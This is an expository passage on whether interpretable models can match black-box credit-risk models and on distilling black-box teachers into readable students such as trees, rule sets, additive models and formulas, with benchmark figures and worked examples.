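The argument can fail for a particular form of model. Suppose that borrowers default mainly when they have a high debt ratio or are new in their job, but not both, and that each condition holds for half the applicants, independently of the other. Applicants with high and low debt ratios then default equally often, and so do new and long-standing employees. A sum of one-feature curves can do no better than predict the average default rate for everyone, although a tree with four leaves captures the pattern exactly. Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing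 by itself.

When direct training gives a disappointing result, an accurate simple model may still exist that the algorithm failed to find. Rudin notes that standard tree algorithms, which choose one split at a time, may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. CORELS instead searches for the best possible rule list. It finished in under a minute on the Broward County data, but such searches can take far longer on other problems.

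A simple model that fits past data well is also likely to do well on new cases. Rudin and Carlson give the basic result, known as the Occam's razor bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model *f* in a finite family *F* satisfies

$$\text{true error}(f) \le \text{training error}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training cases, drawn independently from the same population as the new ones. Take trees with three splits, each chosen from 20 yes-or-no conditions. There are five possible shapes, 20³ choices of conditions and 2⁴ ways to label the leaves, which makes 640,000 trees. With 10,000 loans and 95% confidence, the error on new loans is at most 2.9 percentage points above the training error. For a majority vote of 600 such trees, the same formula allows a gap of 63 points, which is no guarantee worth having. Large ensembles do much better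 than this in practice, so the bound is a reason to trust small models but not a reason to distrust large ones.

### How large the gap is in 2026

The most useful current comparison is TabArena, a public leaderboard for prediction on tabular data. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standings as of October 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries.

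The main interpretable option is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can include terms for pairs of features. Its strongest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many other tables, often artificial ones. They take a new dataset's labelled rows as input and make predictions without further training.

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability, all datasets | Regression (13) | Classification (38) |
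|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,389 | 16.9% | 10.3% | 19.2% |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| Linear, tuned | linear model | 949 | 34.6% | 38.8% | 33.1% |

(The classification figures for the EBM and the linear model follow from the two columns before them.)

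Elo rates models on head-to-head results, and a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. By their ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on nearly three datasets in four, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 39 in 40. Unlike Elo, improvability reflects the size of the wins. It is the average, over the datasets, of how much lower the best model's error is than the given model's.

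For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best model on such a dataset has an AUC of 0.900, the classification averages in the table correspond to AUCs of about 0.890 for TabPFN-3.5, 0.876 for CatBoost and 0.871 for the EBM. The EBM, which is the readable model, therefore scores about 0.005 below the boosted trees and 0.02 below the foundation model. The gap is wider when the target is a number. If the best model's typical error is $1,000, the regression averages correspond to errors of about $1,030 for TabPFN-3.5, $1,115 for CatBoost and $1,200 for the EBM.

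Two other sources report how far foundation models lead boosted trees in plain accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two on 24 classification datasets, and finds an accuracy of 88.8% for the foundation model TabICL and 86.2% for the boosted-tree method XGBoost. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, puts their usual lead over boosted trees at 2 to 4 points.

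Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for classification against the black boxes common when she made it, but it is much weaker against the best models of 2026. TabArena is not a complete test of the claim. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no feature engineering, while Rudin's argument assumes that analysts will improve the features as they go. On the other hand, the EBM is one of the more flexible readable models. The 16 models that Erickson and colleagues began with include no single decision tree, and a tree with four leaves would probably do worse than the EBM. TabArena also averages eight copies of the EBM, so a single copy may score slightly lower.

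The averages hide large differences between datasets. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, an EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. The EBM was within 0.005 of every competing model, a margin the study had set in advance. Selbæk and Hammer found a larger average gap of 0.017 in AUC. A lender can't know from a benchmark how large the gap will be on its own loans, so it has to measure it.

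### What a teacher can add

Training a black box on the lender's loans uses the same outcomes as training an interpretable model on them directly. The black box's estimates can still be better training targets for the interpretable model than those outcomes.

Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is 0.3. Her recorded outcome is 1 if she defaults and 0 if she doesn't, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the teacher's estimate of her risk is right on average and has a standard error of 0.05, its variance is 0.0025, 84 times smaller. The estimate is then as precise as the average outcome of 84 borrowers with the same chance of default.

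The advantage of less noisy targets shrinks when the student averages over many applicants, but any bias in the teacher remains. Suppose a leaf of the student's tree contains *n* applicants with a true risk of 0.3, and the teacher underestimates the group's risk by 0.04. The average of the outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/*n*, which approaches zero as the leaf gets larger. The average of the teacher's estimates has an expected squared error of at least 0.04², or 0.0016, however many applicants there are. With more than about 130 applicants in the leaf, the outcomes give the better estimate. Most leaves of a four-row tree trained on 10,000 loans would be much larger than that. Less noisy targets therefore help most when data are scarce, or when the student has many separate parts to fit.

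A teacher can also label inputs that have no recorded outcome. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, train additive students on a neural network's outputs, so their inputs need no true labels. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, generate artificial inputs, which gives them as many training examples as they can afford to compute. They show how precisely this can place a split. If a feature ranges from *a* to *b* and has a single best split, then with *n* random queries the 95% confidence interval for its position is approximately

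$$\text{estimated split} \pm \frac{3(b-a)}{2n}$$

For a debt ratio between 0% and 100%, 1,500 queries would locate the split to within 0.1 percentage points. But this is the split that best imitates the teacher, so if the teacher's threshold is wrong, the student will copy the mistake precisely. The risk is greatest for the kinds of applicant that the lender has always declined, because the teacher was trained without outcomes for them either.

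Tan and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of inheritance. They trained neural networks on pneumonia patients' data after sorting blood oxygen and breathing rate into categories defined by medical experts. They then trained students on the exact measurements. The students' curves reproduced the category boundaries, although the students had never received the categories as input.

A teacher may also use richer inputs than the student will have, such as an applicant's full bank history. The benefit is smaller than it sounds. Let *x* be the student's features, *z* the additional inputs and *y* the outcome. If the teacher is accurate, its estimates and the recorded outcomes have the same average among applicants who look alike to the student:

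$$E\bigl[\,E(y \mid x, z) \mid x\,\bigr] = E(y \mid x)$$

Here too, the teacher's estimates are less noisy than the outcomes. Suppose that a group of applicants has an average risk of 0.3, and that it splits equally by bank history into people with a risk of 0.1 and people with a risk of 0.5. Within the group, the teacher's estimates then have a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcomes. The student can therefore reach its best possible accuracy with fewer examples, but the teacher's richer inputs do not raise that limit.

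Tabular foundation models can contribute more than other teachers because their earlier training on other tables gives them information that is not in the lender's data. They are also slow to run. In the cardiovascular study, TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds. A lender that distils such a model needs to run it only to label the transfer set, not to score every later applicant.

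### Training the same model on teacher outputs and on true labels

The clearest test is to train the same type of model twice, once on a teacher's outputs and once on the true labels, and compare the results. Distillation has done better in some published tests and direct training in others.

Lu and Lee's simulation favours distillation over fitting a tree directly. They defined a function of two inputs with strong interactions and sampled 50 random points from it. They fitted one decision tree directly to those points and distilled another from a random forest fitted to the same points. They compared both with a reference tree, which had nine splits and was fitted to all 2,601 points of the function. The mean squared error against the reference tree was 6.95 for the distilled tree and 14.56 for the direct tree. The distilled tree generally did better when they repeated the experiment 100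 times. A teacher should help in these conditions, because 50 points is very few for nine splits. The function was also artificial and chosen to be difficult.

Lu and Lee's test on real data is less informative about replacing a black-box model. On 506 records of Boston house prices, their distilled tree predicted almost as well as its random forest and better than a tree trained directly. But their trees have a few readable splits at the top and large subtrees below them. The subtrees preserve the accuracy but make the whole model too large for anyone to read.

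Craven and Shavlik's distilled trees also beat trees trained directly, but the direct trees came from C4.5, which Rudin criticises for choosing splits one at a time. A better search might have closed part of that gap without a teacher model.

Eshbaugh's linear student, by contrast, predicted medical costs less well than a direct linear model. The algebra of least squares suggests how this can happen. Let *X* be the table of inputs, *y* the true labels and *f* the teacher's outputs for the same rows. The coefficients of the two linear models differ by

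$$\hat\beta_{\text{student}} - \hat\beta_{\text{direct}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top (f - y)$$

The right-hand side is a linear model fitted to the gaps between the teacher's outputs and the labels. These gaps come from both label noise and the teacher's errors. Distillation helps the student by removing the noise but hurts it by passing on the errors.

For a linear model with *p* coefficients and *n* examples, noise of variance *σ²* adds about *σ²p/n* to the mean squared error. With 20 features, a constant, 10,000 loans and a noise variance of 0.21, this is 0.21 × 21 / 10,000, or about 0.0004. A teacher can reduce this error very little, so even small systematic errors in its predictions can outweigh the benefit. With 100 loans, the noise would add about 0.044, and a teacher could help noticeably.

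Tan and colleagues did not report additive models trained directly on the labels, but they distilled each kind of student from two different networks, one with a single layer of eight units and the other with two layers of 512. The table shows how well each network and its tree-based additive student predicted the true labels. The figures are errors for Bikeshare and Loan, where lower is better, and AUC in percent for the other datasets, where higher is better.

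| Dataset | Small network | Its student | Large network | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare (error) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan (error) | 2.71 | 2.82 | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Magic (AUC) | 92.52 | 90.44 | 94.06 | 90.75 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 81.81 | 82.01 | 82.18 | 82.24 |
| FICO credit (AUC) | 79.08 | 79.43 | 79.37 | 79.42 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, the students did at least as well as their teachers. On Bikeshare, the large network had 37% less error than the small one, but its student had only 2% less. A sum of one-feature curves could not represent most of what the large network had learned. The loan data fall in between, since the better teacher reduced the student's error by 17%.

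A black box can therefore beat an interpretable model trained directly on the labels for two reasons. The labels may have been too few or too noisy, which a teacher can help with. Or the interpretable model may be unable to represent the pattern, and then better training targets will make little difference.

### A rule for deciding

The lender should first train several kinds of readable model directly on past outcomes, tune them as carefully as it would a black box, and test them on loans kept out of training. It should then train the strongest black box it can and test it on the same loans. Rudin accepts using a black box to find out what accuracy is achievable. She also proposes that the law could require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods, which this comparison would measure.

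The lender should decide in advance how large a gap between the models would matter, and check that the gap it finds is not due to chance. Suppose that on 10,000 test loans the direct tree makes 900 wrong decisions and the black box makes 880. At an average of $5,000 per wrong decision, the tree's 20 extra errors cost $100,000. But if the two models disagree on 600 of the loans, the standard error of the difference is about √600, or 24 decisions. A difference of 20 could easily be luck, so the lender has no good reason yet to prefer the black box.

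If the gap is too small to matter, the lender should deploy the direct model. Lu and Lee similarly recommend distillation only when the black box predicts better than simple interpretable models do. If the gap is large enough to matter, the lender should train a student and compare it with the direct model on real outcomes, not on fidelity. If the student does no better, the lender should try a more flexible but still readable type of model before looking for a better teacher.

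Some organisations have reasons to distil that do not depend on this comparison. A company that buys its risk scores may have no record of outcomes, so it can only train on the scores. A lender already using a black box may want a replacement that changes as few decisions as possible, even if it is slightly less accurate.

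## Choosing a form of interpretable model that can hold what the teacher does

A student can match its teacher only as far as its form allows. If the lender's 600 trees add up many small effects, a four-row tree will copy them badly, however many applications the developer trains it on, while a model made of curves may copy them well. The developer therefore has to choose a form before fitting anything.

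Some student models are meant only to be fast. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that distils a tabular foundation model into a plain neural network or a tree ensemble, one dataset at a time. Both perform nearly as well as the original and predict much faster, but a person can't follow either. The forms below are readable because they are more restricted.

### Three functions that separate the forms

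Suppose each loan application is checked for ten warning signs, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. One teacher outputs the number of signs present. A second outputs 1 if both signs are present in any of five fixed pairs (signs 1 and 2, signs 3 and 4, and so on). A third outputs 1 if the number of signs present is odd, a function known as parity. The table gives the smallest student of each form that copies each teacher exactly.

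| Teacher's output | Decision tree | Set of if-then rules | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of signs | 1,024 leaves | 772 rules and a default | 10 one-feature terms |
| Any of five pairs complete | 63 leaves | 5 rules and a default | 5 pair terms and a cut-off |
| Odd number of signs | 1,024 leaves | 512 rules and a default | impossible, even with all 45 pair terms |

A leaf gives the same answer to every application that reaches it, so a path that skipped one sign would give the same answer to applications with different counts. Every path must therefore test all ten signs, and the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Rules must also test all ten signs if each has to be right wherever it applies, although a default answer of five covers the 252 combinations with exactly five signs. Smaller trees approximate the count poorly. If each sign is present in half of the applications, independently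 of the others, a tree with 32 leaves reproduces at most half of the variance in the count.

The five pairs are easy to express as rules, with one rule for each pair. A tree has to repeat the checks for the other four pairs in two places: where sign 1 is absent, and where sign 1 is present but sign 2 is absent. Each extra pair doubles the number of leaves and adds one, so trees for one to five pairs have 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 leaves.

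Trees and additive models both handle parity badly. Knowing nine of the ten signs doesn't help predict whether the number of negative signs is odd, so every curve and pair term in an additive model is flat. Even a tree with 512 leaves that tests nine signs on every path does no better than chance. But a program can count the negative signs and check whether the count is odd in one line. A formula can also compute parity by multiplying the signs, coded as −1 and 1.

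### Decision trees

In a decision tree, the conditions on the path to a leaf explain the decision, as in the lender's four-row table. Trees work well when the teacher's output changes at a few sharp thresholds, especially where one condition matters only if another holds. For the same reason, they suit some controllers that choose among a few actions.

Decision trees represent gradual effects inefficiently because they approximate them with steps. If risk rises in a straight line with one evenly spread feature, four equal steps reproduce 94% of the variance. If risk is the sum of ten such effects, a tree with four steps for each feature has 4¹⁰ leaves, just over a million, whereas an additive model has ten curves.

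Real tables often contain gradual effects. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models by their average error on a public collection of regression datasets. The foundation model TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63, followed by an explainable boosting machine with four interaction terms at 2.26 and XGBoost's boosted trees at 3.30. Linear regression averaged 4.33, and a single decision tree came last at 4.78. The single trees learned from the outcomes rather than from a teacher. A good teacher might have improved them, but their predictions would still have changed in steps.

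### Rule lists and decision sets

A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, like the CORELS list for predicting arrests. The fourth rule applies only to people whom the first three did not cover, so a reader has to keep all three in mind to understand it. The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can understand each one alone. But two rules may apply to the same person and give different answers, or no rule may apply, so the model needs a way to resolve conflicts and a default answer.

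*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) uses decision sets with two levels. An outer condition selects a group, such as people over 50, and the inner rules apply only within that group. The algorithm searches a large pool of candidate rules and gives higher scores to sets that have few conditions and little overlap between rules, cover most people, and agree with the black box. The user limits the number and length of the rules. Finding the best set is generally intractable, so the algorithm improves a set step by step and is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score.

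Lakkaraju and Caruana tested their decision set on a five-layer neural network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy. With an average of ten conditions per rule, the decision set agreed with the network on about 85% of cases. The other rule-based methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to do as well. They meant the rules to explain the network. If the rules replaced it, they would classify about 15 in every 100 people differently, and a rule with ten conditions is already slow to read.

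Rules can handle counts if they carry penalties. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) approximated networks that had learned people's preferences among recipes. Their students are logic programs in which each violated rule adds a penalty, and the recipe with the lower total ranks higher. Ten such rules with a penalty of 1 each would reproduce the count of warning signs. But the time needed to search for the rules grows exponentially with the amount of data.

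### Additive models with pair terms

An additive model with pair terms calculates a score

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in P} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where *β₀* is a constant, each *f_j* is a curve for one feature, and *P* is a short list of pairs of features that get a joint term. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually the log-odds, which the model then converts to a probability. A reader sees one curve per feature and one coloured grid per pair. An applicant gets a list of contributions that add up to her score.

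Tan and colleagues trained their additive students to minimise the average squared difference from the network's output. Fitting the curves this way worked better than building them from explanations of the network. On the loan data, the students' outputs typically differed from the large network's by 1.74, compared with 3.85 for a sum of partial dependence curves and 4.83 for curves built from SHAP values.

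On Bikeshare, a dataset of bicycle rentals, the curves missed most of what the large network had learned. The student's predictions typically differed from the network's by 0.92, almost as much as they differed from the actual rentals. One likely cause is the commuting peak, which occurs on working days but not at weekends. A pair term for the hour and the type of day could capture that.

The developer still has to choose the pairs. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each added term gives people more to read. TabDistill, a method by Jia and colleagues, uses a teacher model to make this choice. It fits TabPFN to the data and uses an attribution procedure to find which groups of up to three features jointly affect each prediction. It passes the most frequent groups to an explainable boosting machine, which then learns from the real outcomes. The teacher's mistakes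 can therefore lead to a poor choice of terms, but the student doesn't learn to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

They compared nine ways of choosing the terms, seven of them variants of their own method, on 79 datasets. For regression, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52, against 4.64 for the boosting machine's standard selection procedure. For classification, the ranks were 3.05 and 3.81. The choice of method mattered less as the number of terms grew. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and therefore at most 36 pairs, so the method remains untested on wide tables, where choosing terms is hardest.

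### The additive share

Before building an additive student, a developer can estimate how much of the teacher it could reproduce. Let *f* be the teacher's output and *a\** the sum of one-feature curves that comes closest to it in mean squared error. The additive share is

$$\text{additive share} = 1 - \frac{E\bigl[(f(x)-a^*(x))^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var} f(x)}$$

Take a teacher with two inputs, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other:

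$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1x_2$$

Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so does their product, which is also −1 or 1 equally often. The three terms are uncorrelated. For example, the average of *x₁* · *x₁x₂* is the average of *x₂*, which is 0. The variance of the output is therefore 2 + *c*².

When inputs are independent, the best curve for each one is the average output at each of its values, apart from a constant. For *x₁* this is

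$$E[f \mid x_1] = x_1 + E[x_2] + c\,x_1E[x_2] = x_1$$

By symmetry, the best curve for *x₂* is *x₂*. The best additive model is *x₁* + *x₂*, which has a variance of 2, so

$$\text{additive share} = \frac{2}{2+c^2}$$

At *c* = 1 the curves lose a third of the variance, and at *c* = 2 they lose two thirds. In both cases, adding a single pair term makes the copy exact. If the teacher multiplied three inputs instead, pair terms would not help.

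A loss of variance does not always change decisions. Suppose that, among the lender's applicants with at most one missed payment, half have a debt ratio above 40% and, independently, half have been in their job for under two years. The table compares the four-row tree's estimates for these applicants with those of its best additive copy.

| Debt ratio | Years in job | Tree | Additive copy |
|---|---|---|---|
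| above 40% | under 2 | 12% | 10.75% |
| above 40% | 2 or more | 7% | 8.25% |
| 40% or less | under 2 | 3% | 4.25% |
| 40% or less | 2 or more | 3% | 1.75% |

The additive share here is 89%, yet with the lender's limit of 10%, the additive copy and the tree approve and decline the same people. With a limit of 11%, the additive copy would approve everyone in the top group, which the tree declines.

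The simplest way to estimate the share for a real teacher is to run the teacher on a few thousand rows, fit a flexible additive model to its outputs, and calculate the R² on held-out rows. This estimate is usually low, because a more careful fit might do better. Repeating the fit on the same outputs with pair terms and with a small tree shows what each form would add. The developer should measure the share on the scale the student will use, because a teacher with perfectly additive log-odds doesn't have perfectly additive probabilities.

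Partial dependence curves give another estimate but require many more calls to the teacher. With Selbæk and Hammer's settings of 25 points per curve and 300 background rows, 20 features would take 150,000 calls.

The estimate from partial dependence is also not an upper limit when features are correlated. Suppose that the teacher outputs *x₁x₂*, and that both features follow a bell curve with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*. A partial dependence curve for *x₁* averages over all values of *x₂*, as if the two were unrelated. The average of *x₂* is 0, so both curves are flat and the estimated share is zero. But correlated features tend to have similar values, so the product behaves much like a square. Curves proportional to *x₁*² and *x₂*² reproduce this fraction of the variance:

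$$\frac{4r^2}{(1+r^2)^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 64%. Selbæk and Hammer found the same problem on real data, where 48% of the predictors they built from other explanation methods did better than this supposed limit.

Correlation therefore makes an additive student look better, but only while the correlation lasts. If the two features became independent among later applicants, the student with the squared curves would be useless, even though the teacher had not changed.

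### Symbolic formulas

A formula shows how quantities combine, and people can check it against what they know, for example whether a force falls with the square of the distance. Symbolic regression programs find formulas by altering and recombining many candidate expressions and keeping the most accurate one at each length.

This search becomes impractical with many inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made it manageable by first training a neural network whose parts do separate jobs. In their network for moving particles, one part takes two particles and outputs a "message", and another takes the sum of the messages a particle receives and predicts its acceleration. They then fitted a formula to each part. If each part requires a search through a billion expressions, searching for both formulas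 at once would mean 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately would mean two billion expressions.

Cranmer and colleagues' approach worked when they kept the messages small. With 100 numbers per message, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in the most active numbers. With one number per dimension of the space, the forces explained at least 94%, so the messages had effectively become forces. The researchers also found a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from nearby structures. The formulas from their method predicted cases unlike the training data better than the networks did.

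In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) avoided having to know the right message size in advance by gradually pruning the least active numbers from the message during training. They tested four force laws with two message components each. They recovered the correct form for all eight components from the pruned networks, although one lacked a direction and another had a small stray constant. They recovered four of the eight from unconstrained networks.

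For an inverse-square force, their search produced this sequence:

| Length of formula | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0513 |
| 16 | 0.0260 |
| 18 | 0.0128 |
| 20 | 0.0125 |

The software chooses the formula with the largest proportional fall in error for each added symbol, which here is the one of length 18. Apart from constants, it is

$$\frac{m_2\,(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)}{r^3}$$

where *m₂* is the other particle's mass, *r* is the distance, and Δ*x* and Δ*y* are its horizontal and vertical parts. Since Δ*x* and Δ*y* grow in proportion to *r*, the force falls with *r*². The search took about ten minutes on a personal computer.

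Another of their tests shows why a developer should not judge a formula by fidelity alone. They trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced its central part with three equations. On a later stretch of the same path, this replacement raised the squared error from 8.18 to 15.65. But the equations had a much lower average error than the network over 200 paths from new starting points, apparently because the network had learned details of the one path it was trained on.

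Formulas suit teachers that compute a few smooth relationships. They are a poor choice for the lender's 600 trees, which have many thresholds and no reason to follow a compact law. A short formula can also be hard to interpret. When Tan, Soubki and Cranmer studied how a small language model multiplies three-digit numbers, the software selected

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

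The *x₁x₀* part is ordinary multiplication. The rest describes the model's errors, but few readers could say what the sine is doing there.

### Short programs

A program can count, loop and store values, so it can express functions that the other forms can't. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from the Discrete Transformer, a neural network designed for this purpose. As with the force laws, the method worked only when the teacher had suitable parts. On a parity task, all three training runs yielded an almost perfectly accurate 25-line program when the network had one attention head and one small subnetwork, but none did without the subnetwork. Simulating a spring took two attention heads and a 28-line program.

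Programs have also replaced parts of ordinary language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs to replace attention heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The rest of each model was still a neural network.

A program can in principle express any function, which is a drawback for readability. All 600 of the lender's trees, for example, could be written as one long Python file. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses language models to write programs that predict how an agent will behave, and explicitly instructs the models to keep the code short. Even a short program can be harder to check than a table of the same length, because a reader may have to work through a loop several times to see what it does.

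### A new linear model for each case

The forms described so far use one model for all cases. Local distillation, Craig and colleagues' method, fits a separate linear model to each case, so each model can be simple even if the overall pattern is complex. It has three steps.

1. Divide the ordinary linear model's error by the teacher's, using cross-validation, and call the ratio *μ*. If it is 1 or less, the teacher has no advantage, and the method uses the ordinary linear model for every case.
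2. Give each training example *j* a weight *S_j* that depends on how close the teacher's prediction for it is to the teacher's prediction for the new case *x\**. Writing *φ* for the teacher and *σ*² for the variance of its predictions, the weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\phi(x_j)-\phi(x^*))^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

3. Find the coefficients *β* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j S_j\,(y_j - x_j^\top\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n}}\,(\phi(x^*) - x^{*\top}\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

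The weights add up to 1, and *n* is the effective number of examples they cover. The first term fits the student to the real outcomes of similar cases. The middle term pulls the student towards the teacher's prediction for the new case. The last term is the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero.

In the fuel economy example, the teacher was TabPFN, and the method closed 94% of the gap in squared error between a single lasso model and the teacher. For one car, the model predicted 23.7 miles per gallon, and the true figure was 23.9. Its largest coefficients, per standard deviation, were −5.11 for weight and 2.28 for model year. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, and a single model for all cars did not use it.

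The results were similar on 17 benchmark datasets of 159 to 4,177 rows. With TabPFN as the teacher, local distillation beat the single lasso model on all 17 and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage, with a minimum of 72%. The median gap to the teacher was 0.006 in R².

Steps 2 and 3 both need the teacher's prediction for the new case, so the method does not produce a model that can replace the teacher. That prediction also has more influence than the linear form suggests. For the cars, *μ* was 2.03 and the median *n* was 141, so the teacher's prediction typically had a weight of 2.03/√141, or about 0.17. An average example among the 141 had a weight of about 0.007, so the teacher's prediction counted as much as about 24 real cars.

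Local distillation may still help a developer find a lasting replacement for the teacher. Craig and colleagues grouped the local models for individual cars into three clusters that used different features. If a few readable conditions could assign each car to its cluster, three fixed linear models might reproduce much of the teacher's behavior without running it, but the researchers did not test this.

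### How large a model people can follow

In an online study, Lakkaraju and Caruana showed 33 people rules that approximated the depression network. Each person answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classified as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people saw two-level decision sets rearranged around the features in each question.

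| Format | Correct answers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level decision set, rearranged for the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |
| Two-level decision set | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 368.5 |

The slow times for the rule list fit the idea that readers have to keep earlier rules in mind. But the study was small. If the 33 people were split evenly among the three fixed formats, the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst was about six answers out of 55. The study also didn't vary the size of one format while keeping everything else the same, so it doesn't establish a maximum number of rules. The advantage of the rearranged sets suggests that the amount people have to read to answer a particular question matters most.

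How much of a model someone has to read depends on whether they want to understand one decision or check the whole policy. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, an applicant needs to read only the ten conditions on her path. An auditor checking the whole policy has to read 1,024 rows, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. An additive model with 20 features gives every applicant 20 contributions to read, but the auditor has only 20 curves to check. A lender that expects close scrutiny from regulators may therefore prefer the additive model, even if a single decision takes longer to explain.

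A simple form does not guarantee a short explanation. Craig and colleagues also predicted the activity of a cancer-related gene from 17,322 others. Their typical local model was linear but used 94 genes. When they repeatedly refitted the models with a little random noise, typically only 15 of those genes appeared in more than 90% of the refits. Most of the 94 coefficients a reader would have to study therefore belonged to genes that might easily have been left out.

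### Why the features need meanings

A condition such as "feature 37 is above 0.2" is simple, but people can't interpret it unless they know what feature 37 measures. In an example using the Lorenz equations, the network received ten measurements, each a random mixture of the system's three variables, and learned three mixtures of its own. The extracted equations describe the motion well, but in terms of those learned mixtures. The first equation alone has eight fitted constants, while the original system has three in total. A physicist would probably not recognise the system without converting the variables first.

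Compressing the inputs can cause the same difficulty. Fossemò and colleagues sped up their rule search with principal component analysis, which combines the original columns into fewer weighted mixtures. A rule about a mixture of 15 ingredients is readable only if someone can translate it back into ingredients.

The raw inputs for images and text are pixels and words, so developers first have to create meaningful features, such as named visual concepts. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write the features as short pieces of code that each turn a chess position, an image or a text into a number. Decision trees then made predictions from those numbers. The results were often competitive with neural networks. Anyone can inspect how each feature is calculated, but a reader has to understand the code as well as the tree.

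Ordinary tables can contain unreadable features too. Suppose the lender's new tree first checked whether an outside company's credit score was below 620. The lender could tell an applicant exactly which condition led to her refusal, but if she asked why her score was 610, it would have to refer her to the company, whose scoring model is a black box.

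## Building the training data and fitting the student

Once the lender has chosen a form for its new model, it can fit the student in five steps:

1. Choose the transfer set, the applications on which to run the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on each application and record its output.
3. Decide whether to train on the teacher's estimates (soft labels) or only on its decisions (hard labels), and how much weight to give to real outcomes.
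4. Fit the student.
5. Prune the parts of the student that contribute little.

The fitting algorithm is usually a standard one, so most of the choices that affect the result concern the data.

### Choosing the transfer set

The transfer set can include every past application, even those the lender declined. It should resemble the applications the student will score, because the student fits best where it has the most examples. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, a set of 10,000 applications includes only about 200 from them, and a small tree gains little overall fidelity by treating them separately. Adding more self-employed applicants would improve the fit for that group but make it somewhat worse for everyone else. Controllers need a different approach, since their own actions determine which situations they encounter.

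When real applications run out, the developer can add artificial ones. The Occam's razor bound limits how much more often the tree disagrees with the teacher on new inputs than on the queried ones. For a three-split tree at 95% confidence, raising the number of queries from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers that limit from 2.9 percentage points to 0.9.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, an algorithm that grows trees with guarantees of this type, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. The user sets the number of queries, the maximum number of splits and the number of disagreements to tolerate. PAC guarantees hold only for new inputs from the same source as the queries, so a student fitted to artificial applicants has no guarantee on real ones.

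### Labelling the teacher's own training data

A teacher's estimates for the loans it was trained on partly reflect the outcomes of those loans. Suppose a group of applicants has a true risk of 30%, and training has moved the teacher's estimate for each of them halfway towards the actual outcome. The teacher then gives 65% for those who defaulted and 15% for those who repaid. The variance of these estimates is 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0525, a quarter of the outcomes' variance, whereas an accurate teacher's variance was 1/84 of it. A student fitted to these estimates would learn much of the noise that distillation is supposed to remove.

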